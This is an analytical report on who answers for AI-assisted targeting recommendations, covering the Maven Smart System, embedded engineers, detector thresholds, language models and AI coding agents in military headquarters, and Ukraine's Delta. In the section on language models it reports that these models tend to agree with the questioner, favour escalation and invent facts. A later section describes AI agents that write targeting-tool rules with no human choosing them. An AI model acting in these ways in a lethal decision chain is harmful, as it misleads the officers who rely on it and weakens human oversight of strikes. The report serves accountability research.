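# Who answers for an AI-assisted targeting recommendation when engineers work inside military headquarters

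## Who takes part in a targeting recommendation

A targeting recommendation is a proposal to attack a particular object or person, and it often names a suitable weapon. Military staff submit it to someone with the authority to approve a strike. The staff who prepare it form a targeting cell, the group in a headquarters that finds, checks, ranks and nominates targets. In the US armed forces, much of this work now runs through the Maven Smart System, a program built by the American software company Palantir. US forces and NATO use it to view the battlefield and manage targets. Maven is a decision-support system that sorts data and proposes options, while a person formally decides.

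AI targeting programs need technical staff to adapt them to each headquarters and keep them working, and these staff now sit beside the officers who choose what to strike. Some are the supplier's employees, some are government civilians, and some are military personnel. Ukraine has its own wartime software teams. When a strike goes wrong, as in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, anyone asking who was responsible has to consider the technical staff as well as the analysts, lawyers and commanders, whose duties are older and better defined.

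### One target, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the American manual for targeting. It divides targeting into six phases, which can overlap, from the commander's first guidance to the assessment of damage. An imaginary walled compound where an enemy army may be storing missiles can illustrate the order of the phases.

A drone or satellite records the compound. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, computer-vision models mark possible targets in such footage with a yellow box on the user's screen, and analysts remain responsible for checking the label. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of the next step in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief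 digital and AI officer. With three mouse clicks, he turned an object on the map into a "detection" and passed it into a workflow. Staff then open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on one site.

Analysts then establish what the compound is and what it does for the enemy. They assess how much losing it would reduce the missile supply, how soon the enemy would feel the effect, and how fast the enemy could rebuild. Certified analysts measure the exact coordinates of the point where a weapon should land. Once the folder meets the command's quality standard, the compound goes onto a list of candidate targets.

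The staff also compare the compound with government files. A no-strike list names places that international law or the force's own rules protect, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have mistaken a site's function, or that soldiers and civilians both use it, the command can ask the national intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies. They add that an agency's reply does not limit the commander's authority, and that the agency does not share the risk of the strike. They also call for the no-strike list to be updated continuously. The check depends on that updating, because if a barracks became a clinic after the last revision, the file would still describe a barracks.

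Legal review is part of what the manual calls validation. A board checks whether the compound fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's instructions on when it may use weapons. The staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises on these questions. A compound that passes joins the list of approved targets, or a restricted list if conditions attach to it, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Specialists then match weapons to the target, and trained staff estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. The decision to strike may not rest on that estimate alone, and if the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

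The land, air and sea components of the force then each nominate targets for a coming period, often a single day, and staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list. They mark the point on the list where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The commander of the whole force approves, rejects or changes the list, and may delegate that decision. The units then ordered to attack must confirm the target's identity before they fire and keep checking during the attack. Afterwards, analysts look for evidence that the weapon hit, estimate the damage, including harm to civilians and their property, and recommend whether to strike again.

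This process can take anywhere from minutes to months. For a target that turns up during the current day's operations, the staff follow a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and several steps may run at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold such targets to the same general standards but allow less detail in the folder.

Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets struck with Maven's help in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because several headquarters shared the work and planners can prepare many target folders before a war begins. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the most efficient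 American targeting cell of the Iraq war. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than two thousand in the wartime one. This compares exercises with a war, but if the comparison holds even roughly, each person now handles far more recommendations than before.

### What each person signs for

To sign for something here means to put it forward as one's own work or decision, whether or not a form carries a signature.

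The intelligence analyst signs for the factual claim that an object is at a given place and serves a given purpose. The analyst's section, the intelligence directorate, also maintains the candidate target list and the no-strike list, so it is the first to answer for an out-of-date entry.

The targeting officer, who may belong to the intelligence or the operations staff, signs for the judgement that attacking a particular object with a particular weapon would serve the commander's purpose, given the estimated adverse consequences. The operations directorate manages the list of approved targets and can nominate targets for the ranking.

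The legal adviser signs an opinion that the attack would be lawful given the facts in the target folder. The adviser does not establish those facts or approve the strike. A commander may go ahead against legal advice but would then bear the consequences.

The commander takes formal responsibility for the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the commander ultimately responsible for validating targets, even when a board reviews them, and only the joint force commander may accept the extra risk that comes with the most urgent targets. But the commander normally receives a summary. Targeting staff condense each target folder into a brief, and planners condense the plan into a briefing.

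People who sign off later rely on the judgments of those who signed earlier. If the analyst is wrong about the building, the lawyer can give a sound opinion and the commander can make a defensible decision, both based on that mistake. In a small cell that handles hundreds of targets, fewer people have time to recheck the imagery and notice the error.

The 2018 manual lists staff duties in a joint headquarters for intelligence, operations, logistics, planning, civil affairs and law. It lists none for the person who adjusts the software that the analyst uses to view the building and the targeting officer uses to view the weapons.

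### The technical staff in the room

An embedded engineer is a technical worker based day to day inside a military unit or headquarters but outside the chain of command. Many are forward deployed engineers, whom a company places with a customer to configure and adapt its software there. Some sources call them field service engineers. The arrangement follows from the Pentagon buying software as a service, which means the customer pays for continuing use while the supplier maintains and updates the program. Stanley described Maven as Palantir's "software-as-a-service product".

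Palantir relies on other suppliers, whose staff may never enter the headquarters. According to CSIS, the AI company Anthropic supplied the large language models in Maven, which let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English. In 2026 the Pentagon told its vendors to remove the models after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

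Government civilians do technical work as well. Sean Batir, for example, was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military, until he left government in 2025. The armed services also have programmers in uniform, and some reservists come from the technology industry. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. Uniformed programmers and reservists on duty are inside the chain of command, so the term "embedded engineer" does not cover them even when they do the same work.

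| Technical worker | Employer | Who can dismiss the worker | Who can take the worker out of the headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineer | Palantir or another supplier | The company | The company, or the government by barring entry, withdrawing a security clearance or using its rights under the contract |
| Government civilian | The Defense Department or one of its agencies | The agency, under civil-service rules that give most staff notice and a chance to reply | The civilian's own managers, or the commander by barring entry |
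| Uniformed programmer | An armed service | The service, through an administrative discharge or a court-martial | The commander, by order |
| Reservist from industry | A company in civilian life and an armed service when on duty | Each employer, from its own post only | The commander, while the reservist is on duty |

A commander who depends on a company engineer's work can send the engineer home, but only the company can reprimand, retrain or dismiss its employee. A reservist can lose a commission and keep the civilian job, or lose the job and keep the commission.

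The boundary between these workers and ordinary users is also becoming harder to draw, because some users now do a little engineering themselves. According to CSIS, which draws on Palantir's own documents, one of the company's tools lets users without programming skills build and release functions that run on a language model. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said that operational units rebuild the process his office gives them. James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

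### Three senses of answering

Suppose the compound was a clinic. When the families, the press or a court ask who answers for the strike, they may want any of three things. They may want an explanation of which image the analyst relied on, when someone last updated the file and why the weapon options appeared in that order. They may want somebody to face a penalty, such as a reprimand, prison, or the loss of a command or contract. Or they may want somebody to repair the harm by paying compensation, rebuilding the clinic or correcting the database before the next strike.

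Compensation, punishment and explanation can each happen without the others. A government can pay a bereaved family without admitting anything. A commander can lose a post while the family learns nothing new. An engineer can fully explain the fault to colleagues, who fix it the same evening, and face no consequences.

In this report, accountability means being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. Telling a journalist exactly what went wrong does not make an engineer accountable, because the journalist cannot discipline anyone. A company that drops an engineer from a project without asking what happened also falls short of holding the engineer accountable, because it has heard no explanation.

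Moral responsibility requires no such audience. It concerns whether a person deserves blame, given what they knew and could have done. An engineer who suspected that the file was out of date and kept quiet may deserve blame, even if no law or contract required a warning and nobody ever asks. Liability is narrower and means being legally open to punishment or to paying compensation. Someone who did nothing blameworthy can still be liable, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness, and a person who deserves blame may not be liable.

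### The programme behind the software

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in surveillance footage, which its aircraft were collecting faster than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir joined soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since. In 2022 the Pentagon split the work between the geospatial agency, which took the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. The department signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir for the system in May 2024, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (March 2026) reported that every combatant command, the top level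 of US operational headquarters, was using the system.

That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the department to make the system a programme of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains that this status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, told the outlet that it also signals to the armed services that they must take on training and maintenance; formal training had been missing. Feinberg moved oversight from the geospatial agency to the AI office and wrote that the new status would "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". Those lines cover who manages the product, not who answers for a particular strike, and it has become hard to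 find out who the manager is. Under a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across government, the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, on 13 November 2026 according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's website used to name its Maven programme director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the site now lists only Stanley and his principal deputy, that an anonymous source said Solsbury no longer holds the post, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who does.

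## How embedded engineers shape a recommendation

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a summer evening in 2020 when soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps looked at satellite images in a command post in North Carolina. A program had already scanned the images and picked out one object for them to confirm, a decommissioned tank. They confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

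The soldiers made the decision, but technical staff had already connected the satellite feed, trained a model on pictures of tanks, set how certain the model had to be before it marked something, and linked the confirmation to the launcher. Engineers usually change settings rather than work on one target, and each setting applies to every target the software processes until somebody changes it again.

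### The 18th Airborne Corps and its suppliers

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) studies how the corps and its suppliers turned Maven into a working targeting tool. Probasco's team at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. They also watched one development exercise, in June 2023, and checked company names against federal contract records. The corps was a partner in the project, sharing data and letting the researchers attend training events. Probasco wanted to know how the Army had adopted new software so quickly, so her paper is good evidence on how soldiers and engineers worked together. She did not measure how often the software was wrong, and the paper is weak evidence on that question.

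The corps developed the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ranged from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Work ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed so that each exercise would expose what had failed. Officers set goals for a cycle instead of fixed requirements, and sometimes gave several suppliers the same task to compare results. One contractor, ECS Federal, recruited the other companies and dropped some of them. Another, MORSE Corporation, ran the testing. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. Some companies began work before they had a final contract, or worked at a loss.

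Suppliers also sent field service engineers. At the June 2023 exercise, the researchers saw several of these engineers working beside soldiers and marines, teaching them the system and noting which features helped or frustrated them. Palantir's engineers had gone with the corps on several deployments abroad. They told Probasco that working close to the users let them improve the software faster and strengthened their ties to the unit's mission and people.

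Soldiers said they noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, took the problem to the developers, and worked with them on new versions until it handled different conditions better. Probasco presents this as a success, and it probably was. She does not say whether it happened in an exercise or on a deployment, who approved the new version, or whether anyone rechecked the detections the algorithm had made while it was performing worse.

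Some soldiers switched an algorithm off when they saw its accuracy fall. Probasco counts this as justified scepticism, since they had learned enough about the tool to know when to distrust it. But switching an algorithm off also changes the recommendations, because objects it would have marked go unmarked. A colleague who takes over the desk may see no marks on the map and assume there is nothing there.

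### Data feeds and labels

According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told a conference that the alliance's version took in 15 systems in less than a year (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026). Engineers have to connect each source by converting its format, aligning its coordinates and clock with the rest, and choosing how often it refreshes.

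The refresh interval can affect whether a protected site appears on the map. If drone detections reach the map within seconds but the no-strike list reloads once a night, a hospital that staff added to the list at noon would stay off the map until the next morning, and nothing on the screen would show that it was missing.

Maven also relies on what Palantir calls its ontology, a layer that ties data and models to real things such as facilities and equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators during Iran war*). Somebody has to decide which records belong to one building and, where two databases disagree about its use, which one the screen shows. An intelligence officer may decide this, but if no officer does, the decision falls to whoever writes the connection between the databases. Even a correct record can become outdated. Satellite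 analysis indicates that the school in Minab was once inside a naval compound, until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

People also label the images that computer-vision models learn from, marking the tanks in them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, says one algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022 Maven's staff cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Even these performed poorly on snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Whoever labels the next images has to decide whether a tank without a turret still counts as a tank. If it does, analysts will see wrecks among their targets, but if it does not, they may miss a damaged tank that can still move.

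### The confidence threshold

A detector normally scores each object it picks out, and the software displays only objects that score above a cut-off called the confidence threshold. An engineer who lowers the threshold shows the analyst more real targets but also more mistakes.

Loosening a detector's threshold can change the list of flagged objects more than one might expect. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 200 are real targets. With a strict threshold, the detector finds 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. An engineer then loosens the threshold, so the detector finds 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 3% of the other objects.

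| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets flagged (of 200) | 180 | 190 |
| Other objects flagged (of 9,800) | 98 | 294 |
| Total flagged | 278 | 484 |
| Share of flagged objects that are real | about 65% | about 39% |

The loose threshold adds ten real targets and 196 false ones to the analysts' list. Someone could truthfully tell the commander that detection had risen from 90% to 95%, even though the list had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong.

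The list can also get worse when nobody changes the threshold. If the same detector, on the strict setting, moves to a quieter area with only 20 real targets among 10,000 objects, it flags 18 of them and about 100 harmless objects. Only about 15% of the objects it flags are real targets. The number of false alarms depends on how many harmless objects there are, and a quiet area has nearly as many of those as a busy one.

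Whether to accept 196 extra false alarms for ten extra targets depends on what the targets are, how well the staff can check them, and what stands nearby. A commander might accept the false alarms when looking for warships in empty sea but not in a town. The commander's guidance is supposed to cover such judgements about risk, but in the software this one is a numerical threshold. Neither Probasco nor CSIS gives the thresholds in Maven or names the people who may change them.

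### How accurate the detectors are

The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's reporting in February 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of that reporting, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Most of its training images showed deserts, and its success rate fell in other terrain. These figures are nearly three years old and describe the models of that time. They don't include the false-alarm rate, so we can't calculate from them what share of Maven's flags were real.

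Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that when special operators in Somalia first received Maven's algorithms, more than half of the detections were wrong. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with help from a Maven contractor, they found it sometimes useful, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

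Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gives a different account of the early history. According to the online magazine Pirate Wires, he said in a 2026 speech that the first models could detect cars and people well enough, but the project struggled because the staff around them still worked with whiteboards, slides, paper and email. Both accounts may be right. A detector can find most of the cars in a video and still produce a list that is mostly wrong, as in the invented example, and a staff that passes the list on by email will quickly lose patience with it.

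Official statements include no newer figure. In 2023 Mark Munsell, whose directorate at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) oversaw Maven, told a conference that its detection performance was classified (Via Satellite, 2023). NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's successes better models that "meet or exceed human detection", but gives no number, test or terrain. A paper from the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point makes a weaker claim, that algorithms can outdo people in the amount of data they cover, "but not necessarily in accuracy". Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

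Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, and today's models may well beat the old figures, though an outsider cannot check that. A commander also needs to know more than a model's average performance, because a detector that matches analysts over desert may do much worse over a snowy town. NGA has begun to accredit computer-vision models, starting with a pilot that DefenseScoop (2024) described. By May 2026 it was inviting companies into a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

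### Ranking and display

Once staff have accepted a target, the software helps them choose what to hit it with. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and a screen on which the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS does not list expected harm to civilians, which trained staff estimate separately, among these factors. Suppose an engineer sorts the list by time to strike by default. The nearest aircraft then appears first, even if it carries a heavier bomb than one that would arrive ten minutes later. The officer can still choose the second aircraft, but has to look for a reason to do so.

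Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, as Stanley put it in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). This has spared staff much error-prone copying from one screen to another. It has also removed some accidental checks, because a person copying a coordinate by hand sometimes notices that it is in the wrong place.

The map's colours can also affect how people judge a target. In the version that Bloomberg described, yellow outlined potential targets, and blue outlined friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones. A hospital missing from the data gets no blue outline, which can make it look like a permitted target. People in one headquarters may also see different maps. Probasco explains that Maven can restrict data and adapt the display to the user's role or security clearance, which let NATO members join an exercise in 2023. A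 lawyer and an analyst discussing the same target may therefore see different facts, and an engineer will often have set up those different views on somebody's instructions.

Engineers also build into the software the number of approvals a strike needs. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence work, says the system adapts to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law and with a person still involved. A company representative gave the example of a message that goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only has to release the missile. By their account, the military chooses the degree of automation and the company implements it as on-screen steps.

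Manson's reporting suggests that a quick approval step can make its user less sceptical of the software. An army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first came to trust it and described agreeing with it in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Manson, reports that the targeter could see little of why the software had flagged each object. This is one person's account, and a practised analyst may check a picture faster than an outsider would expect. Still, an engineer can change the step so that the reason for a flag or the age of the image appears before the button. That would slow the targeter down, and Probasco found that the corps's commander judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting.

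### Seventy-two seconds

Army leaders hoped Maven would help firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. MeriTalk reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth repeated this goal as NGA's director. At that pace, a hypothetical targeting cell of 20 people would have 72,000 seconds of working time an hour, or 72 seconds per decision. If an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer shared that time equally, each would have 24 seconds.

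Nobody has shown that a cell of 20 works at that pace in war, but the calculation shows how much each setting matters as the pace rises. With the two thresholds in the table, 20 people with one hour for the whole list could give each flagged object about four minutes at the strict setting and two and a half at the loose one. Loosening the threshold therefore makes the list less reliable and also leaves less time to catch the errors.

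Probasco compares the 20 people with the much larger Iraq war cell, but does not say whether matching its performance means matching its speed, number of targets or accuracy. She also does not say whether the 20 include the field engineers. The count excludes the companies that wrote, tested and repaired the software between exercises, although some of the headquarters' work has moved to them. Chad Wahlquist, a Palantir architect, repeated the comparison in March 2026, according to the personal website article *Integrated AI*, but added no new measurement.

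Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. This does not absolve the programmers, because a detector with a loose threshold is performing as programmed when it sends analysts more objects than they can check. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

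### Changes made in the middle of a war

The 90-day cycle applies to exercises. In the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a US targeting cell in Europe worked with algorithms that did not suit snow or Russian tanks. Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss the staff's response in a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. The staff gathered more satellite images, called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business to demand better algorithms, and had the models retrained overnight on pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. By May the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing locations to the Ukrainians, including 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus. The Americans called them "points of interest", which avoided implying that the United States was choosing targets in the war.

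When engineers retrain a model overnight, they have little time to find out what else has changed. A model retrained on snow may do worse on mud, and the analysts using it will be the first to notice. The 2026 accreditation process takes 90 days, so unless NGA finds a way to check updates faster, a retrained model will be used for weeks in a form the agency has not examined. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, pushed the military to use barely tested systems in live wars and argued that they would not improve otherwise. The problem with snow in Ukraine gives his argument some support, because no exercise in North Carolina would have revealed it, but the early errors harm people near the targets.

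When the Iran war began in February 2026, leaders of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put the command's own data scientists and engineers on the operations floor for the first time. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that the group produced about 33 apps in the first two weeks. When operational staff brought them a problem, the engineers and data scientists had 24 hours to deliver a first working version, which they then refined from feedback. The apps ran inside Maven, where other commands could use them, and some are still in service. This was logistics work, and Samuelson described no targeting tool. But targeting staff also use Maven, and the same method could also be used to build tools for them.

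### Language models inside Maven

Large language models add another layer between the data and the commander. Palantir's software connects Maven to these models through several tools, according to CSIS, which relied on company documents. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to the organisation's own information, and Maven Logic is for users who cannot program. An anonymous official at NGA, which ran part of the programme, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity, whereas US forces actually struck just over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war.

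In the interview with Bateman, Manson said that the language models do not find the targets, but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. That distinction is not firm. Sean Batir, Maven's former chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and pick out patterns over time. If a model reports that trucks gather at a certain warehouse every night, the analyst will probably open that warehouse's file next, so the model has affected which object gets attention without marking any object itself. Its report also carries over the detector's errors, which are harder to notice in a neat paragraph about a pattern than on a map full of doubtful yellow boxes.

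Engineers influence these answers through the model they connect, the documents it can search, and its standing instructions for how to reply. Samuelson's team built an app that gave the head of Transportation Command a summary of the past day in about 15 seconds, work that used to take four or five people hours. In a targeting headquarters, whoever writes the instructions for such a summary would decide whether it includes the date of each image and mentions disagreements between sources. Those instructions would apply to every summary, whereas an officer who condenses target folders makes these choices for each folder and can explain them when the commander asks.

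Replacing the model also changes the answers, even when the screen looks the same. Anthropic's models are being phased out of Maven. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of these Maven would use. Manson told GZERO Media that the military knows the models tend to agree with the questioner, favour escalation and invent facts, and that it lacks sufficient fixes for any of these problems. The tendencies differ between models, so staff who have learned where one tends to go wrong have to learn again after a switch.

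### When soldiers or AI agents write the tool

So far the engineer has been a person with a technical job, but that description is becoming less reliable. *At Palantir's Developer Conference, AI Is Built to Win Wars*, a 2026 magazine report, describes the company's engineers as now focused on helping customers build their own tools. David said that at NATO, Palantir's engineers supply the software and models while military users build the applications. There were fewer than 50 applications when he spoke, and he expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year.

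In April 2026, the US Army ran a five-day tool-building competition on Vantage, a data platform that uses Palantir's tools. Sulzona and Daker (2026), in *Soldiers don't wait for AI. They build it*, report that 42 teams took part and that Palantir engineers taught classes, answered questions while the teams built, and sat on the judging panels. The winning tools, which were live on the platform within days, were for work such as aircraft maintenance and land purchases, not targeting. The judges scored mission impact, technical depth, innovation, execution and human-AI collaboration, but had no separate category for how often a tool was wrong or the consequences of its errors.

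When soldiers build the tools, it is easier in one respect to hold the author of a change accountable. A sergeant, unlike a company engineer, is in the chain of command, so an officer can order the sergeant to explain or withdraw a tool. But the sergeant did not choose the underlying model and may know less than the engineer about how it fails. The sergeant is responsible if the tool leaves image dates out of its summaries, but if the model produces a false date, the sergeant is responsible at most for failing to test for it. Authorship gets harder to trace once other units use the tool. Probasco recommended a library of vetted applications so that units could share what they build. This would save effort and bring some checking, but an analyst in one command would then rely on choices that someone in another command made for a different purpose.

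Changing a tool involves four steps that different people may carry out: requesting the change, writing it, testing it and releasing it for use. In the weather case, the soldiers requested the change and the developers wrote it, but Probasco does not name who released the new version. At Transportation Command, the operators requested changes, the command's own specialists wrote them, and much of the testing came from the operators' feedback. A soldier who builds a tool alone may do all four steps in an afternoon.

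An AI agent can write the software instead of an engineer. The tools in the Army's competition included "AI Forward Deployed Engineers", Palantir's name for an assistant that builds on its platform from plain-language instructions. AI agents may also write parts of Maven. According to CSIS, neither the government nor its suppliers have said whether they do, although Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, praised Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools in March 2026. AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so it would be surprising if Maven contained no code written by them.

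An officer might ask such an agent for a page that lists the most urgent targets first. The agent has to turn "urgent" into a rule. It might sort by how soon an aircraft can arrive, or by how soon the target is likely to move, and the two rules will put different targets at the top. The officer sees a page that works and puts it into use. No person has chosen the rule. Asking for the page and releasing it arguably makes the officer the rule's author, but in a weaker sense than a commander owns a plan the staff wrote, because the commander can ask the staff why they ranked one target over another, and the staff had reasons. An agent can produce an explanation too, but the officer would need to check it against what the code does.

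The company that made the agent has a weaker claim to authorship because it may not know that the page exists, and the supplier of the underlying model has a weaker claim still. Only the person who released the page could have stopped that particular rule from reaching a targeting cell. That person is therefore the best candidate for author, provided they could see the rule and had time to test it on real cases before others relied on it. An officer who cannot read the code and has 24 hours to deliver meets neither condition.

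## How Ukraine staffed its battlefield software

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has drawn the technical staff behind its strikes from three sources. Ukrainian volunteers and programmers wrote software that the state later took over, above all a digital battlefield map called Delta. Foreign companies, chiefly Palantir, supplied software and worked with Ukrainian staffs. Allied officers and analysts at headquarters in Germany located Russian forces and sent the locations to Ukraine.

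| Arrangement | Who employed the technical staff | Who approved strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Nobody at first, since they were volunteers; later the armed forces and the defence ministry | Ukrainian commanders |
| Palantir | The company, alongside Ukrainian programmers who built on its software | Ukrainian commanders |
| Headquarters in Germany | The US and allied armed forces and intelligence agencies | Ukrainian commanders, within American limits on which targets the allies would help with |

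In every row, a Ukrainian commander formally answers for the strike. The rows differ in who could explain an error in the software or the intelligence behind the strike, and in whether anyone in Ukraine could compel that person to do so.

### Delta, from volunteers to the defence ministry

Delta began with Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group known for its work on drones. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* puts the start of the work in 2016, while CEPA, another Washington think tank, puts it in 2015. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link data across all its forces.) The first product was a map of enemy positions for soldiers fighting in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine.

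Some of the volunteers soon became soldiers. Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* traces the first version to military unit A2724, which members of Aerorozvidka formed after joining the armed forces in 2016. After the unit was disbanded, the Center for Innovation and Development of Defense Technologies, which the defence ministry launched in 2021, took over its work. CSIS says the centre took Delta over from Aerorozvidka in 2023. Both dates can be right if the ministry had the centre for two years before it owned Delta, but neither account explains the overlap. This leaves it unclear who was responsible for Delta in 2022, the first year of the full-scale war, when the team released more than 30 updates.

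That is about one release every twelve days, against the 90-day cycle that the 18th Airborne Corps used for Maven. The centre, which Scroll.media compares to a medium-sized software company, now manages, develops and maintains Delta. State ownership has made it harder to hire engineers and update regulations, according to CSIS, but development has gone faster than under the volunteers alone.

In August 2024 Ukraine officially adopted Delta for the whole defence sector, including the border guard and the police. In 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said he had signed a decree to introduce it at all levels of the armed forces. The defence publisher Janes reported the decree but thought it unclear whether Delta would become the main system, because many soldiers used a rival called Kropyva. Kropyva, which first became popular with artillery units, exchanges data with Delta but is not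 fully integrated with it.

Soldiers still write parts of the system. The 411th territorial defence battalion developed Vezha, a tool that streams drone footage to command posts and lets analysts mark what they see. The ministry's centre then improved it and built it into Delta. Vezha took much the same route as the American soldiers' apps described above, except that in Ukraine one office takes over the tool and can be asked about it afterwards.

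Delta also keeps unusually good records for anyone investigating a mistake. In 2024 its users were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Each object has a classification, an image and details of its source, so a user who doubts a mark can contact the person who made it. The system never deletes data. If a unit shelled a farm workshop because somebody had marked it as a vehicle depot, an investigator could in principle find the mark, its image and the soldier who made it.

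This is harder when software makes the mark. The ministry's centre also built Avengers, a program that detects equipment in drone and camera footage. In September 2024 the ministry reported that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces a week. CSIS repeats the claim that the program can tell decoys from real equipment but gives no error rate. The source of such a mark might be a drone pilot who supplied the video but never identified the object as a tank.

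The published accounts are least clear about who approves strikes. One Delta module, Target Hub, lets units draw up target lists and assign strike tasks on the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025). The same screen can therefore show both the recommendation and the order. CSIS does not say what rank must approve the order, or whether a lawyer sees it first. Shmyhal said that Ukrainian forces were using Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, roughly six times the American average in the Iran war. The two counts probably do not measure the same thing, since a drone crew's target may be a single truck, but it is hard to imagine a full target folder for each of 2,000 strikes a day.

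A commander can demand an explanation from a soldier who places a wrong mark and punish carelessness, and superiors in the defence ministry can do the same to an engineer at the centre. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which the Ukrainian state can give orders to everyone involved. It is unclear whether the state has ever used that power over an engineer. CSIS talked to Delta's developers and describes the system's speed and reach at length, but discusses no mistaken strike. The defence minister has also changed at least twice since Shmyhal's decree.

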